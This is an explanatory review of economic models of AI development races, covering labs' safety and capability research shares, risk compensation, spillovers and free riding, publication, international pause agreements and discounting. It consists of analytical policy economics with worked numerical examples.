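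To see why both changes have this effect, suppose that all the danger comes 16 months into the takeoff. By then the labs have learned $16\sigma$ units, which has shrunk the danger to $e^{-16\sigma}$ of its original size. One more month of learning removes a fraction of about $\sigma$ of what is left, or

$$\sigma e^{-16\sigma}$$

of the original danger. This comes to 1.5 percent at a yield of 0.02, 2.3 percent at 0.0625 and 1.1 percent at 0.172. If the yield is low, a month teaches the labs too little to be worth much. If it is high, they have already removed most of the danger that another month could have reduced.

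Gan's full calculation also subtracts the danger of keeping existing models in use for another month. This moves the peak to a higher yield, close to the baseline of 0.086 for labs at racing speed. A large enough rise or fall in the yield therefore makes a month of delay worth less than the 8.25 percent that racing labs demand. When the yield rises, the labs speed up and reach the dangerous levels with less knowledge. This makes a month of delay more valuable, and they stop accelerating when its value is back at 8.25 percent. When the yield falls to three quarters of the baseline, a month is worth less than 8.25 percent at any speed, so the labs go as fast as they can.

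In the first two rows, raising the yield from three quarters of the baseline to the baseline cuts the research share from 95 to 50 percent, so better safety research can slow a race if that research starts out unproductive enough. It is unclear which side of the peak real labs are on. The model is also a poor guide to very low yields, because at half the baseline Gan finds no equilibrium in which all labs choose the same share.

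Labs under a common rule also speed up when the yield rises by a quarter, from 69 months to about 58, so speeding up is not in itself a sign of rivalry. After years of slow development, these labs have so much safety knowledge that a 10 percent higher yield makes another month a third less valuable to them, compared with 2 percent less valuable at racing speed. Racing pressure in the strict sense, the gap between 8.25 and 0.25 percent, is the same at every yield.

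The assumption of a very dangerous takeoff matters less here than elsewhere in the model. If the hazard were lower at every point, so that the probability of catastrophe at full speed was 25 percent, and Gan refitted $\kappa$, the benefit of a month of delay and the benefit that labs demand from it would shrink together. Raising the yield by a quarter would then lower the probability of catastrophe to about 19 percent at unchanged speed and about 20 percent in the race.

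Suppose a regulator requires every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research, which speeds up its safety learning by a factor of about 1.6. If labs did capability research at the same speed as before, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But labs raise their capability research to 75 percent of compute, so the probability falls only to 54 percent. It would be 4 percent with the same safety share under a common rule.

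In that case, and wherever the table shows a research share of 95 percent, the labs have no compute left for customers. They can do this only because Gan leaves revenue from customers out of their payoff. A real company that needed the income would stop raising its research share sooner, so the largest increases in speed are probably exaggerated.

### Risk compensation

People often take more risk when an activity becomes safer, a response known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, explains how an AI developer with no competitors could do the same.

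In his main example, a lab chooses a capability level $A$ after others have done an amount $S$ of safety work. (Here $S$ counts work, and doubling it halves the danger from each unit of capability.) The world survives with probability $e^{-A/S}$. Survival gives the lab a payoff of $A + k$ and catastrophe gives it zero, so $k$ measures how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The lab maximises

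$$(A+k)\,e^{-A/S},$$

which leads it to choose $A = S - k$, or no risky capability at all if $S$ is below $k$.

If $k$ is zero, the lab raises capability in proportion to safety work, and the chance of survival is 37 percent however much safety work others do. If $k$ is 1, more safety work can lower the chance of survival. With one unit, the lab doesn't deploy anything dangerous and survival is certain. With two units it deploys, and the chance of survival falls to 61 percent, then to 47 percent with four. Trammell compares this with aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

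Later safety work did make flying much less deadly, because airlines could gain little by flying more recklessly. Capability may have a similar limit. If $A$ cannot exceed 1 in the example, four units of safety work raise the chance of survival to 78 percent and ten raise it to 90 percent.

A model by Robert Trager and four co-authors adds competition. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a case in which every company learns of a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. A few years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before, because companies have used the breakthrough to build more capable, riskier systems to beat their rivals. The improvement lasts if companies are already at a performance boundary, where further gains in performance are too expensive. Small safety advances may therefore do the most good among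 careless companies, which are likely to be at that boundary already. The labs in Gan's model reach a similar boundary at a research share of 95 percent, where any further rise in the yield would lower the risk without making them faster.

How serious this concern is depends largely on how much capability developers are holding back for safety. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety advance would raise total risk in practice, because this happens in the model only under two restrictive assumptions. Trammell thinks it is a serious possibility when a developer is using far less capability than it would if safety were not a concern. A commenter replied that AI developers currently show little such restraint, so they have little to relax. Trammell mostly agreed, but expects developers to show more restraint if future systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

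Evidence of risk compensation in other fields is mixed. Studies of NASCAR find strong compensation, as one might expect where a slightly faster car can win, but many studies of other activities find little or none. Trammell suspects that some of these studies fail to detect it because people take years to notice that something has become safer.

### When labs can cut their own safety work

Gan's labs respond to better safety research only by going faster, because their safety share is fixed. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, firms choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance $p$. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

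$$s = c\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}, \qquad p = X_p^{\beta},$$

where $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the compute it uses for safety and performance. The exponent $\theta$ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Greater safety knowledge would raise $c$.

Suppose two identical firms have square-root returns to both kinds of compute, $\theta = 1$, and each would lose as much from a disaster as it would gain from winning. The probability of a disaster starts at 16 percent, and new knowledge then doubles $c$. If the firms left their compute unchanged, the probability would fall to 8.5 percent. In equilibrium, each firm cuts its safety compute by 26 percent and raises its performance compute by 37 percent, so the probability falls only to 11.3 percent. Economists would call the cut in safety compute crowding out. Gan's model has no counterpart to it, so that model may understate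 how much of a safety advance rivals would offset.

Jensen and colleagues focus on the price of compute. If compute becomes cheaper and a firm doubles both uses of it, the firm's odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With square-root returns, the odds rise by 19 percent at $\theta = 0.5$ and fall by 16 percent at $\theta = 1.5$. Among identical firms, a higher compute price makes the race safer only if $\theta$ is above $\alpha/\beta$. In that case, safety knowledge has to keep growing just to offset cheaper compute.

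They also find that a large enough subsidy to one firm brings the probability of a disaster as close to zero as desired, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely. They solved the model numerically at many parameter values but did not prove these results, and each firm in the model decides only once.

### A firm that can afford to ease off

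Growing knowledge makes a firm slow down in the model of Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. Two firms compete to make a discovery, and the winner gets a patent. Each builds up knowledge $Z$ through research effort $u$ and loses a fraction of it over time. Its chance of making the discovery at any moment, if nobody has made it yet, is

$$b_1 u + b_2 Z^{\psi},$$

so past research keeps working for the firm even if it does less today. Most earlier models of patent races either left knowledge out or had the firm that was behind give up.

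If $\psi$ is 1, a firm always spends less on research as its own stock of knowledge grows, and the follower always spends more than the leader. In one example, the leader starts with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the follower with none. The follower would have a 14 percent chance of winning if the race ended at once. By outspending the leader throughout, it raises its chance over the whole race to 28 percent. The leader can spend less because it remains the favourite. This pattern is less reliable when knowledge has increasing returns. At $\psi = 2$, the follower outspends the leader from every position in only 13 percent of the cases that Doraszelski solves.

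This is not very reassuring for AI safety, because the knowledge helps a firm win but does not make anything safer. If the same logic applied to a stock of safety knowledge, a developer that already knew a lot about safety would cut back on safety research, as the firms in the previous example cut back when $c$ doubles.

While the leader slows down, its rival also works harder. At $\psi = 1$, the two firms together spend more when one is far ahead than when the same total knowledge is divided equally. In an AI race, the danger could come from the follower's effort. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and that people also responded to their opponent's earlier actions.

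### One decision for the whole race

The labs in Gan's model cannot ease off in this way, because they choose their research shares at the start and never revise them. As safety knowledge grows throughout the takeoff, no lab can change its speed, move compute into safety or react to a rival's lead. Each row of the yield table describes a separate race with its own rate of learning, so the table can't show whether a single race would ease halfway through as knowledge built up.

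The value of a pause at different dates suggests roughly what labs might do if they could change speed. On the full-speed path, that value falls from 11.7 percent at the start to 3.6 percent at month 15, and a racing lab requires 8.25 percent before it will pause. If its rivals kept to their course, the lab would gain from pausing for a month at any time in roughly the first year, but not later. Labs that could vary their speed might therefore start more slowly and race hardest near the end, when they know the most about safety. But their rivals would see the early pause and might either wait too or try to extend their lead.

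## Who benefits from safety research: spillovers between rivals

The labs in Gan's race model all learn about safety at the same rate, and none learns from the others. In practice, researchers publish papers, change jobs and study competitors' products, so part of what one developer learns reaches others that did not fund the research. Economists call this a spillover. AI research has at least three kinds of spillover, which affect a race differently.

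| Spillover | Incentive to do safety research | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety findings make rivals safer | Weaker, because others get part of the benefit | Less danger at any given speed, but labs may speed up |
| Safety findings also advance capability | Stronger, if a lab can keep the advance to itself | Faster |
| Capability findings reach rivals | No direct effect | Slower among labs that share everything at once, but a country that holds back loses its lead sooner |

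### Free riding on shared safety knowledge

A simple invented example shows how much safety research labs might leave undone. Suppose $N$ identical labs each lose $L$ if a catastrophe happens at any of them. Each unit of safety knowledge costs $c$, and $S$ units reduce the cumulative hazard from $h$ to $he^{-S}$.

If every finding reaches every lab, a little more knowledge reduces the hazard at the rate $he^{-S}$. A lab acting alone counts only its own loss, so it stops paying for research when $Lhe^{-S}=c$. A joint planner counts the losses of all $N$ labs. The two build

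$$S_{\text{alone}}=\ln\frac{Lh}{c}, \qquad S_{\text{joint}}=\ln\frac{NLh}{c}.$$

The shortfall is $\ln N$, regardless of $L$, $h$ and $c$. For three labs it is 1.10 units, or about 13 months of research at Gan's yield of 0.086 units a month. This shortfall makes the hazard three times as high as the labs would jointly choose.

Secrecy makes the outcome worse. If labs share no findings and each causes $h/N$ of the hazard, a lab's research protects only against the part it causes. Each lab then builds a safety knowledge stock of $\ln(Lh/Nc)$, which is $\ln N$ less than under sharing. The table uses three labs, $h=0.3$ and $L=100c$.

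| | Knowledge at each lab | Research paid for by all labs | Cumulative hazard | Cost per lab, including expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge, labs act alone | 2.3 | 6.9 | 0.030 | 5.3$c$ |
| Shared knowledge, labs act alone | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.010 | 2.1$c$ |
| Shared knowledge, joint planner | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.003 | 1.8$c$ |

Sharing halves total research and still cuts the hazard by two thirds, because three secretive labs each have to make the same discoveries. It also gives the labs more than nine tenths of what they could gain from a joint plan, even though they still free ride. A regulator could instead forbid sharing and make each lab take the losses of all three into account. Each lab would then build 3.4 units of safety knowledge on its own, as much as the three build together when they share voluntarily, and the total research cost would be three times as high.

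These results depend on several assumptions. The remaining hazard is small enough to roughly equal the probability of catastrophe. Every unit of knowledge costs the same, sharing is free and immediate, and a lab gains no customers by being safer than its rival. Development speed is fixed, so the labs cannot respond to better protection by racing faster, which they do in Gan's model.

The labs also have equal amounts to lose. If one stood to lose twice as much as each of the others, it would build 4.1 units by itself and the other two would contribute nothing.

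Free riding between labs may be the smaller part of the problem. Suppose society's loss from a catastrophe is a thousand times the combined loss of the three labs. A planner who counted the whole loss would build $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, more units of safety knowledge than the labs would jointly choose. An agreement among the labs to pool their research would close the 1.1-unit gap from free riding but leave the 6.9-unit gap.

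*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI companies do too little exploratory safety research. Such research has large upfront costs, and its results are mostly ideas, which spread to competitors more easily than equipment does. Trout is concerned with work that might require a scientific breakthrough, such as developing systems with mathematically verified safety guarantees, rather than incremental improvements to established methods. Companies have already extensively refined one such method, training a model on people's ratings of its answers.

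The evidence includes a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts said that safety research should be prioritized more or much more. This is consistent with an undersupply of safety research but does not show that spillovers cause it, since impatience or overconfidence could also cause it.

Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents, perhaps through one mutual insurer that the AI companies own. Because that insurer would pay for accidents at any of the companies, it would have a reason to fund research that helps them all. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, concedes that insurers would not fund speculative new ways of building AI that are unrelated to their customers' existing products. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the labs collaborate on safety research directly.

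Competition can encourage businesses to invest in safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The supplier's safety training helps all of them, and each business can do further training that helps only itself. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The supplier may invest too little, since its fees capture only part of the benefit. The model covers accidents such as toxic answers or bad advice, but not catastrophes, which would harm rivals whether or not they had invested.

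### Leaving research to others

Free riding can get worse when knowledge accumulates. In a 1991 paper, Chaim Fershtman and Shmuel Nitzan studied people who repeatedly contribute to a common stock. In their equilibrium, each person gives less as the stock grows. Giving more today therefore causes the others to give less later, so everyone gives less today than if they had all committed to their future contributions.

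We can apply this to the three labs by adding a second period in which more capable systems make the unprotected danger 20 times as high and better tools make safety research 20 percent cheaper. In that period, the labs will continue research until another unit is no longer worth its cost, however much they learned earlier. Each unit they learn in the first period is therefore one fewer to learn in the second.

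If the rivals' later research is fixed, a lab that learns a unit now saves $0.8c$ of its own later spending, so the unit's net cost is $0.2c$. If all three labs instead respond by cutting their later research equally, the lab saves only $0.27c$ and the net cost is $0.73c$. In the first period, the labs build 5.0 units when their rivals' later research is fixed and 3.7 when they can all cut back. A joint planner would build 6.1. The ability to cut back therefore lowers first-period research by 1.3 units, in addition to the 1.1-unit shortfall from the planner's level that exists without it, and makes the first-period hazard 3.7 times as high.

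One lab's safety research gives its rivals less reason to do their own if labs can see what others have learned and if one finding can substitute for another. For example, once a lab publishes a test for a particular kind of deception, rivals have less reason to develop one. If findings instead build on each other, as they do in the growth equation when $\phi$ is above zero, publishing might lead rivals to do more research.

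It could also reverse if a safety method is useless until somebody finishes it. Suppose the method takes two units of work and is worth 1.5 units to each of two labs. Neither lab would do all the work alone, but once one has done half, the other would gain by doing the rest.

If a binding commitment made every lab spend a fixed share of its compute on safety, a discovery by one lab could not lead the others to cut back. A voluntary pledge is less reliable. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote, over the next four years, a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. Trout notes that the company later disbanded the team responsible for this work.

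There appears to be no model in which rival AI developers choose their safety research over time and the resulting stock spills over between them. Fudenberg and Koh let a shared safety threshold rise at a fixed speed, and Gan fixes each lab's safety share, so neither includes the choice that creates free riding. Jensen and colleagues let firms choose their safety effort, but only once. It is therefore unknown how free riding would change the results on racing. If labs left safety research to each other, the safety yield would fall, and a large enough fall would speed up the race in Gan's model. But a lab would also have more to gain from pausing if its pause did not lead its rivals to do less research.

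### Safety research that advances capability

Safety research often also makes AI systems more useful. Trout gives the example of hallucinations, where a language model presents false claims as fact. They cause accidents and keep banks and other cautious customers from relying on AI, so a company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to prevent frequent, visible failures, but much less reason to work on rare catastrophes.

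*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* tests how much this overlap matters for one regulated lab. In the test, a unit of compute used for safety research advances capability as much as 0.2 units used for capability research. The regulator limits how much service customers can lose, and must set the lab's compute shares before knowing whether the overlap exists. If customers can use all the compute that becomes free at the end of the takeoff period, the regulator allocates 50 percent of the lab's compute to capability research and 14.5 percent to safety research.

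With these shares, the probability of catastrophe is 58.1 percent without the overlap and 58.7 percent with it. The overlap makes capability research less than 2 percent faster, which shortens the takeoff period by about six days. But if the regulator had known about the overlap, it could have reduced the probability by another 5.4 percentage points. It would have moved more compute into safety, since some of that compute would still have advanced capability.

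The model does not include rival labs. In a race, a lab might use the extra capability to get ahead instead of doing more safety research, and it would have a reason to keep its findings secret.

The three-lab illustration shows how much protection secrecy could prevent. Suppose each unit of safety knowledge also gives the lab that discovers it a commercial advantage worth two thirds of the research cost. If the labs could share the safety part and keep the commercial part, each would effectively pay only a third of the cost, and together they would build 4.5 units, as much as the joint planner did before. If they have to keep everything secret to protect their advantage, each builds only 3.4 units. Each lab then has no more protection than when findings had no commercial value and were shared freely, although the three labs together do three times as much research. The calculation also leaves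 out the danger that the added capability creates.

### Publishing capability findings

Gan finds that the race would end if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. The labs would then all work from the same frontier. If one lab's research brought the end of the takeoff period forward by a month, its rivals would also reach it a month earlier, so the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize would not change.

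Publication also leads each lab to take more of the danger into account. With a shared frontier, a lab that brings arrival forward by a month changes the hazard from the whole industry's development, whereas with separate frontiers it increases only the hazard from its own. Each lab then weighs the same danger against the same benefit as it would under a common rule, so in the calibration the labs slow to the common-rule pace of 69 months.

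Publication would be less effective in practice. If labs publish with a delay, the contest partly returns. A lab that turned a three-month delay into a three-month head start would have a 39 percent chance of winning against two rivals, instead of 33 percent. Labs could also keep their best research private. Gan's result doesn't include a way to stop them, and publishing safety findings or letting outsiders monitor safety compute would not remove the reward for a secret lead in capability.

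The shared frontier advances with the labs' average research effort, so three labs that pool their work progress no faster than one did alone. If their discoveries complemented each other, publication would let the same amount of research produce more progress. Labs that shared everything could offset this gain by doing less research, but labs that kept even a small competitive advantage might not.

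The result also assumes that contributing to the shared frontier has no separate cost. If labs had to pay for their contributions, each would want the others to do the work. This free riding, which also makes safety research too scarce, would slow capability research, and the frontier might advance more slowly than under a common rule.

Publication has another drawback that Gan leaves out of this model, which is that foreign rivals can read the findings too.

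### Rival countries

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. Copying the leader's discoveries closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month and at first accounts for about 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

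If findings spread half as fast, catching up takes 14.9 months, so the leader can pause for longer without losing its lead. The global probability of catastrophe then falls from 29 to 18 percent, assuming the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. Publishing everything could therefore slow the labs within a country but make it harder for their government to hold them back.

Spreading safety knowledge has the opposite effect on danger. In the table, both countries complete their takeoffs, and the danger lasts until the second one finishes. Each month, the follower normally learns half as much about safety as a lab does at the usual safety share.

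| Leader's policy | Probability of catastrophe, follower learns alone | Probability if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 99 percent | 94 percent |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute into safety | 94 percent | 47 percent |
| Puts 7.7 percent of compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety | 90 percent | 35 percent |

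Sharing safety findings achieves little during a full-speed race because the leader has not had time to learn much. Sharing helps far more once the leader slows down and does more safety research. Slowing down without sharing doesn't help much, since the follower's poorly protected systems remain dangerous.

Two countries can also agree to pause together. If the danger ends when the first country finishes, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent. If the danger lasts until both countries finish, the 24-month pause still leaves it at 79 percent.

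But either country might secretly resume development. In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an unanswered secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Inspections can deter cheating if they are likely enough to catch it in time for the other country to respond, but both countries must also be willing to pay for them. With the example's monitoring costs, these conditions require a response time of at least 6.9 months.

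The available time shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch up, but one that cheated after two years of compliance would need only 5.7 months. The agreement can last until about month 19. After that, adequate inspections would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

Safety research can extend the agreement. Suppose the follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both countries comply. This lowers the probability of catastrophe in a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. When Gan applies the same proportional reduction to the risk in the example, restraint becomes worth 2.6 instead of 2.5. That makes cheating less tempting and the countries willing to pay more for inspections, so the agreement can last until about month 25. Halving the monitoring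 cost would extend it to almost month 32.

A larger stock of safety knowledge can also make a country's threat to restart development more believable. If an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The rival has no reason to believe the threat, so inspections cannot deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough that the threat becomes believable. In this version of the model, the agreement can hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

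These dates depend on invented national payoffs and monitoring costs. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when an agreement is possible. The period is also shorter between similar countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the agreement to start.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

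In Gan's model, the follower picks up the leader's discoveries whether or not the leader wants it to. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask when a leader would share technology voluntarily. The title of this preliminary draft refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under a treaty in which they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

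Two states in the model accumulate ordinary AI knowledge, which benefits them in every period. Enough knowledge leads to transformative AI, but nobody knows how much is needed. Each state that does research risks causing an accident that harms both. Under a technology-sharing deal, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older piece of knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. If either state breaks the deal, they return to racing or the follower eventually gives up.

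The follower gets technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The expected number of accidents per period is half that of a race because only one state does research. The follower can use the shared technology safely because the leader has already tested it.

When ordinary AI knowledge brings small benefits, a large enough gap can prevent a race, since the follower has little to gain from catching up. With larger benefits, the gap may need to be in a middle range. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to win, and if it is three or more behind, the leader is not worried enough to share.

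Sharing technology with the follower may work when paying it money would not. A leader that got far enough ahead would have no reason to keep paying, and the follower would anticipate this. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that such deals can work when neither state can monitor the other perfectly.

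The stocks in Stafford and Trager's model represent capability, and the model does not include investment in safety. A state's research is as likely to cause an accident in a late period as in an early one, however much the state has learned.

A leader can offer useful technology to a follower that agrees not to race, and threaten to withhold it if the follower breaks the deal. This threat would probably be less effective with safety findings. If the follower's accidents would also harm the leader, the leader has reason to share safety findings even after the follower starts racing again, so the follower could expect to receive them anyway.

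## Discounting and the timing of safety research

Safety research uses resources now and produces benefits later, so its value depends on how heavily a decision-maker discounts the future. The discount rate $r$ can represent a society's impatience or a firm's cost of capital. A government's short horizon has a similar effect but is harder to express as a rate.

A society that discounts at 2 percent a year gives a benefit 100 years away 14 percent of the weight of the same benefit today. If a firm's cost of capital, the return its investors require, is 10 percent a year, profits 18 months away get 86 percent of the weight of the same profits today.

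Governments may not discount smoothly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration. Suppose a government counts only what happens before an election in 12 months. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, about 11 percent of the full-speed hazard falls in the first year, so this government would count a 15 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. It might welcome a pause, because that would push most of the danger past the election, but it would see little value in research that protects the systems in use in month 18.

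### Why an impatient society still becomes safe

In Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, if $\gamma$ is above 1 and safety research is productive enough, the hazard falls to zero at any positive discount rate. The planner never lets the expected yearly loss, $\delta V$, rise above $1/\varepsilon$. As people get rich, the utility of a year of life approaches its upper limit $\bar u$, and an endless future of such years, discounted at $r$, is worth about $\bar u/r$. Measured in years of current consumption, this is

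$$V \approx \frac{\bar u\,c^{\gamma-1}}{r}, \qquad\text{so in the long run}\qquad \delta \le \frac{r}{\varepsilon\,\bar u\,c^{\gamma-1}} .$$

The discount rate $r$ is constant in this limit, while consumption $c$ grows forever. Doubling $r$ doubles the hazard that a society of a given wealth will accept, but with $\gamma = 1.5$, a fourfold rise in consumption cancels out that increase.

Impatience therefore affects how much danger society faces before it becomes safe. The later model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. The 2 percent row of the table is their example. The other rows assume that halving the discount rate doubles the value of the future, which is roughly true.

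| Discount rate | Years until first sacrifice | Peak hazard per year | Chance of surviving forever, $\gamma=1.5$ | Chance of surviving a century at the long-run hazard, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 | 0.10 percent | 77 percent | 85 percent |
| 2 percent | 25 | 0.16 percent | 65 percent | 61 percent |
| 4 percent | 48 | 0.26 percent | 48 percent | 31 percent |

The discount rate does not change how fast the hazard eventually falls when $\gamma = 1.5$, but it determines the level at which the hazard settles when $\gamma = 0.5$.

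Aschenbrenner cites financial data that suggest people discount the future at 2 to 5 percent a year purely out of impatience. He argues that this impatience would constrain even perfect institutions. But his planner also gives later generations no extra weight for being larger. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, counting the additional people is equivalent to lowering the discount rate by one percentage point.

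A higher discount rate also reduces the stock of safety knowledge, because research is an investment. With the values used earlier for this model and $\lambda = 1$, the share of people who do research settles at 32 percent with a discount rate of 1 percent, 24 percent at 2 percent and 16 percent at 4 percent. In the long run, nearly all of these researchers work on safety. Raising the discount rate from 2 to 4 percent leaves the stock's long-run growth rate unchanged but makes the stock 54 percent smaller at $\phi = 0.5$ and 18 percent smaller at $\phi = -1$.

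### Spending on AI risk without counting future generations

The growth models describe centuries, while Jones asks how much people should spend now to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone in ten years. In his baseline, the extinction risk is 1 percent. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. People discount at 1 percent a year, value their remaining lives at $10 million each and give no weight to future generations.

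Jones's March 2025 draft finds that people with no concern for future generations should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. If they have a modest concern for future generations, assumed to be as numerous as people alive today, the best share is 29.5 percent. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn inputs and no concern for future generations. The best share averaged 8.1 percent, though it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

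These shares look too high given the draft's own value of life. At a GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the equation includes ten years of spending in the effect on risk but only one year in the cost. If both sides cover ten years, the best share in the baseline is zero. It rises to 8.3 percent for an extinction risk of 5 percent and to 15.8 percent for a risk of 10 percent.

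With this correction, concern for future generations matters when the risk is small. At a 1 percent risk, purely selfish people would spend nothing, while people with the modest concern described above would spend about 2.7 percent of GDP. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers were 5 and 10 percent, and at either level self-interest alone justifies large spending.

Discounting matters less because the danger is near. For a 10 percent risk, raising the discount rate from 1 to 3 percent a year lowers the best share from 15.8 to about 13.6 percent if the value of life is held fixed.

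*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even with a low estimate of AI risk and a 3 percent discount rate, a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid that risk. The calculation assumes that the payment is certain to remove the danger, so it gives an upper limit on what safety could be worth. Jones instead tries to estimate what the spending would achieve.

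### When patience helps rivals hold back

A firm with a low discount rate cares more about the profits it would lose in a later disaster. Fudenberg and Koh find that whether this favours pacing over racing depends on how the hazard changes as firms move further above the safety threshold. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, a lower discount rate favours pacing. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate has no effect on either of the cutoffs that separate racing from pacing.

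To see why, suppose two firms are tied on the threshold. Each firm's expected profit at any date is its profit at that date multiplied by the chance that no disaster has happened yet. With a constant hazard, expected profit grows at the rate $(a-b)-\delta$ if both firms race and $g(a-b)$ if both pace. The two paths start at the same level, so the one that grows faster is higher at every later date and is worth more however the firm weighs early dates against late ones. The same argument applies to a leader whose rival always races. Its expected profit also grows at $a-b-\delta$ if it races, but at $ga-b$ while it paces.

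When the hazard grows with distance, the expected-profit paths of racing and pacing cross. Suppose the hazard rises by 3 for each unit of distance, with $a=2$, $b=1$ and a unit of time equal to 30 years, as in the earlier examples. Racing gives the higher expected profit for the first 20 years, while the firms are still close to the threshold, and pacing does after that. An impatient firm gives more weight to the early years, when racing has the higher expected profit.

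The next table uses a threshold that rises at $g=0.9$.

| Discount rate per year | Pacing is an equilibrium for slopes of at least | Racing is an equilibrium for slopes up to | Equilibria at a slope of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 percent | 1.2 | 2.7 | Pacing |
| 10 percent | 2.2 | 4.8 | Racing and pacing |
| 13.3 percent | 3.2 | 6.8 | Racing |

With a constant hazard, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 0.2 in every row. Patience can still matter for firms that start above the threshold, because they have to wait before they are safe. At a constant hazard of 0.3, tied firms will pause for up to 4.6 years if they discount at 6.7 percent a year, 2.5 years at 10 percent, and 1.7 years at 13.3 percent.

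Development costs nothing in this model, so a lower $r$ affects only how firms value later profits. In practice, a company that can raise money cheaply can also buy more computing power, so we can't infer from the model that cheap capital makes a race less intense.

Patience alone would do little to reduce the risk in Gan's race. Racing labs accept a month of delay only if it removes 8.25 points of cumulative hazard, and discounting and the share of the hazard that each lab ignores together account for only 0.75 of those points. Labs that did not discount would still require 7.5 points. They would take about 20 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 70 percent.

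Greater impatience would make the race worse, however. If the labs discounted at 9 percent a year instead of 3, they would require 9.75 points, because each lab ignores the danger to the others, which triples the effect of its own discounting. No month of delay is worth that much at any speed in the calibration, so the labs would go as fast as they can, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same increase in the discount rate would shorten the takeoff from 69 to 55 months and double the probability of catastrophe from 6 to 12 percent.

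### Early or late safety work

In Aschenbrenner's growth model, society moves effort into safety late, once it is rich enough. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* reaches the opposite conclusion for an AI takeoff. In its model, a regulator may move compute from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff. Capability research keeps half of all compute, so the transfer doesn't change when milestones arrive.

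| Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5 percent throughout (full speed) | 75 percent |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 58 percent |
| 25.8 percent for the first 12 months, then 5 percent | 52 percent |
| Over a third at the start, falling in steps to 5 percent by month 15 | 51 percent |

Customers lose the same total amount of services in each of the last three rows, so doing the work earlier lowers the probability by almost 7 percentage points without any further loss to them. A simple rule that changes the shares once achieves most of that reduction.

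The difference from the growth models comes from three assumptions. One is that the regulator's budget gives a unit of customer services the same weight at every date, whereas in the growth models sacrifices become easier as people get richer. Ordinary growth over 18 months is too small for this difference to matter, but it could matter a great deal if AI made people several times richer before the danger peaked.

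Gan also assumes that danger ends with the takeoff. Safety knowledge gained near its end therefore has little time to reduce risk, whereas in a growth model such knowledge can protect people for centuries. If some danger continued after the takeoff, the case for early work would be weaker, but with a flat safety yield the best plan would still do more of the work early.

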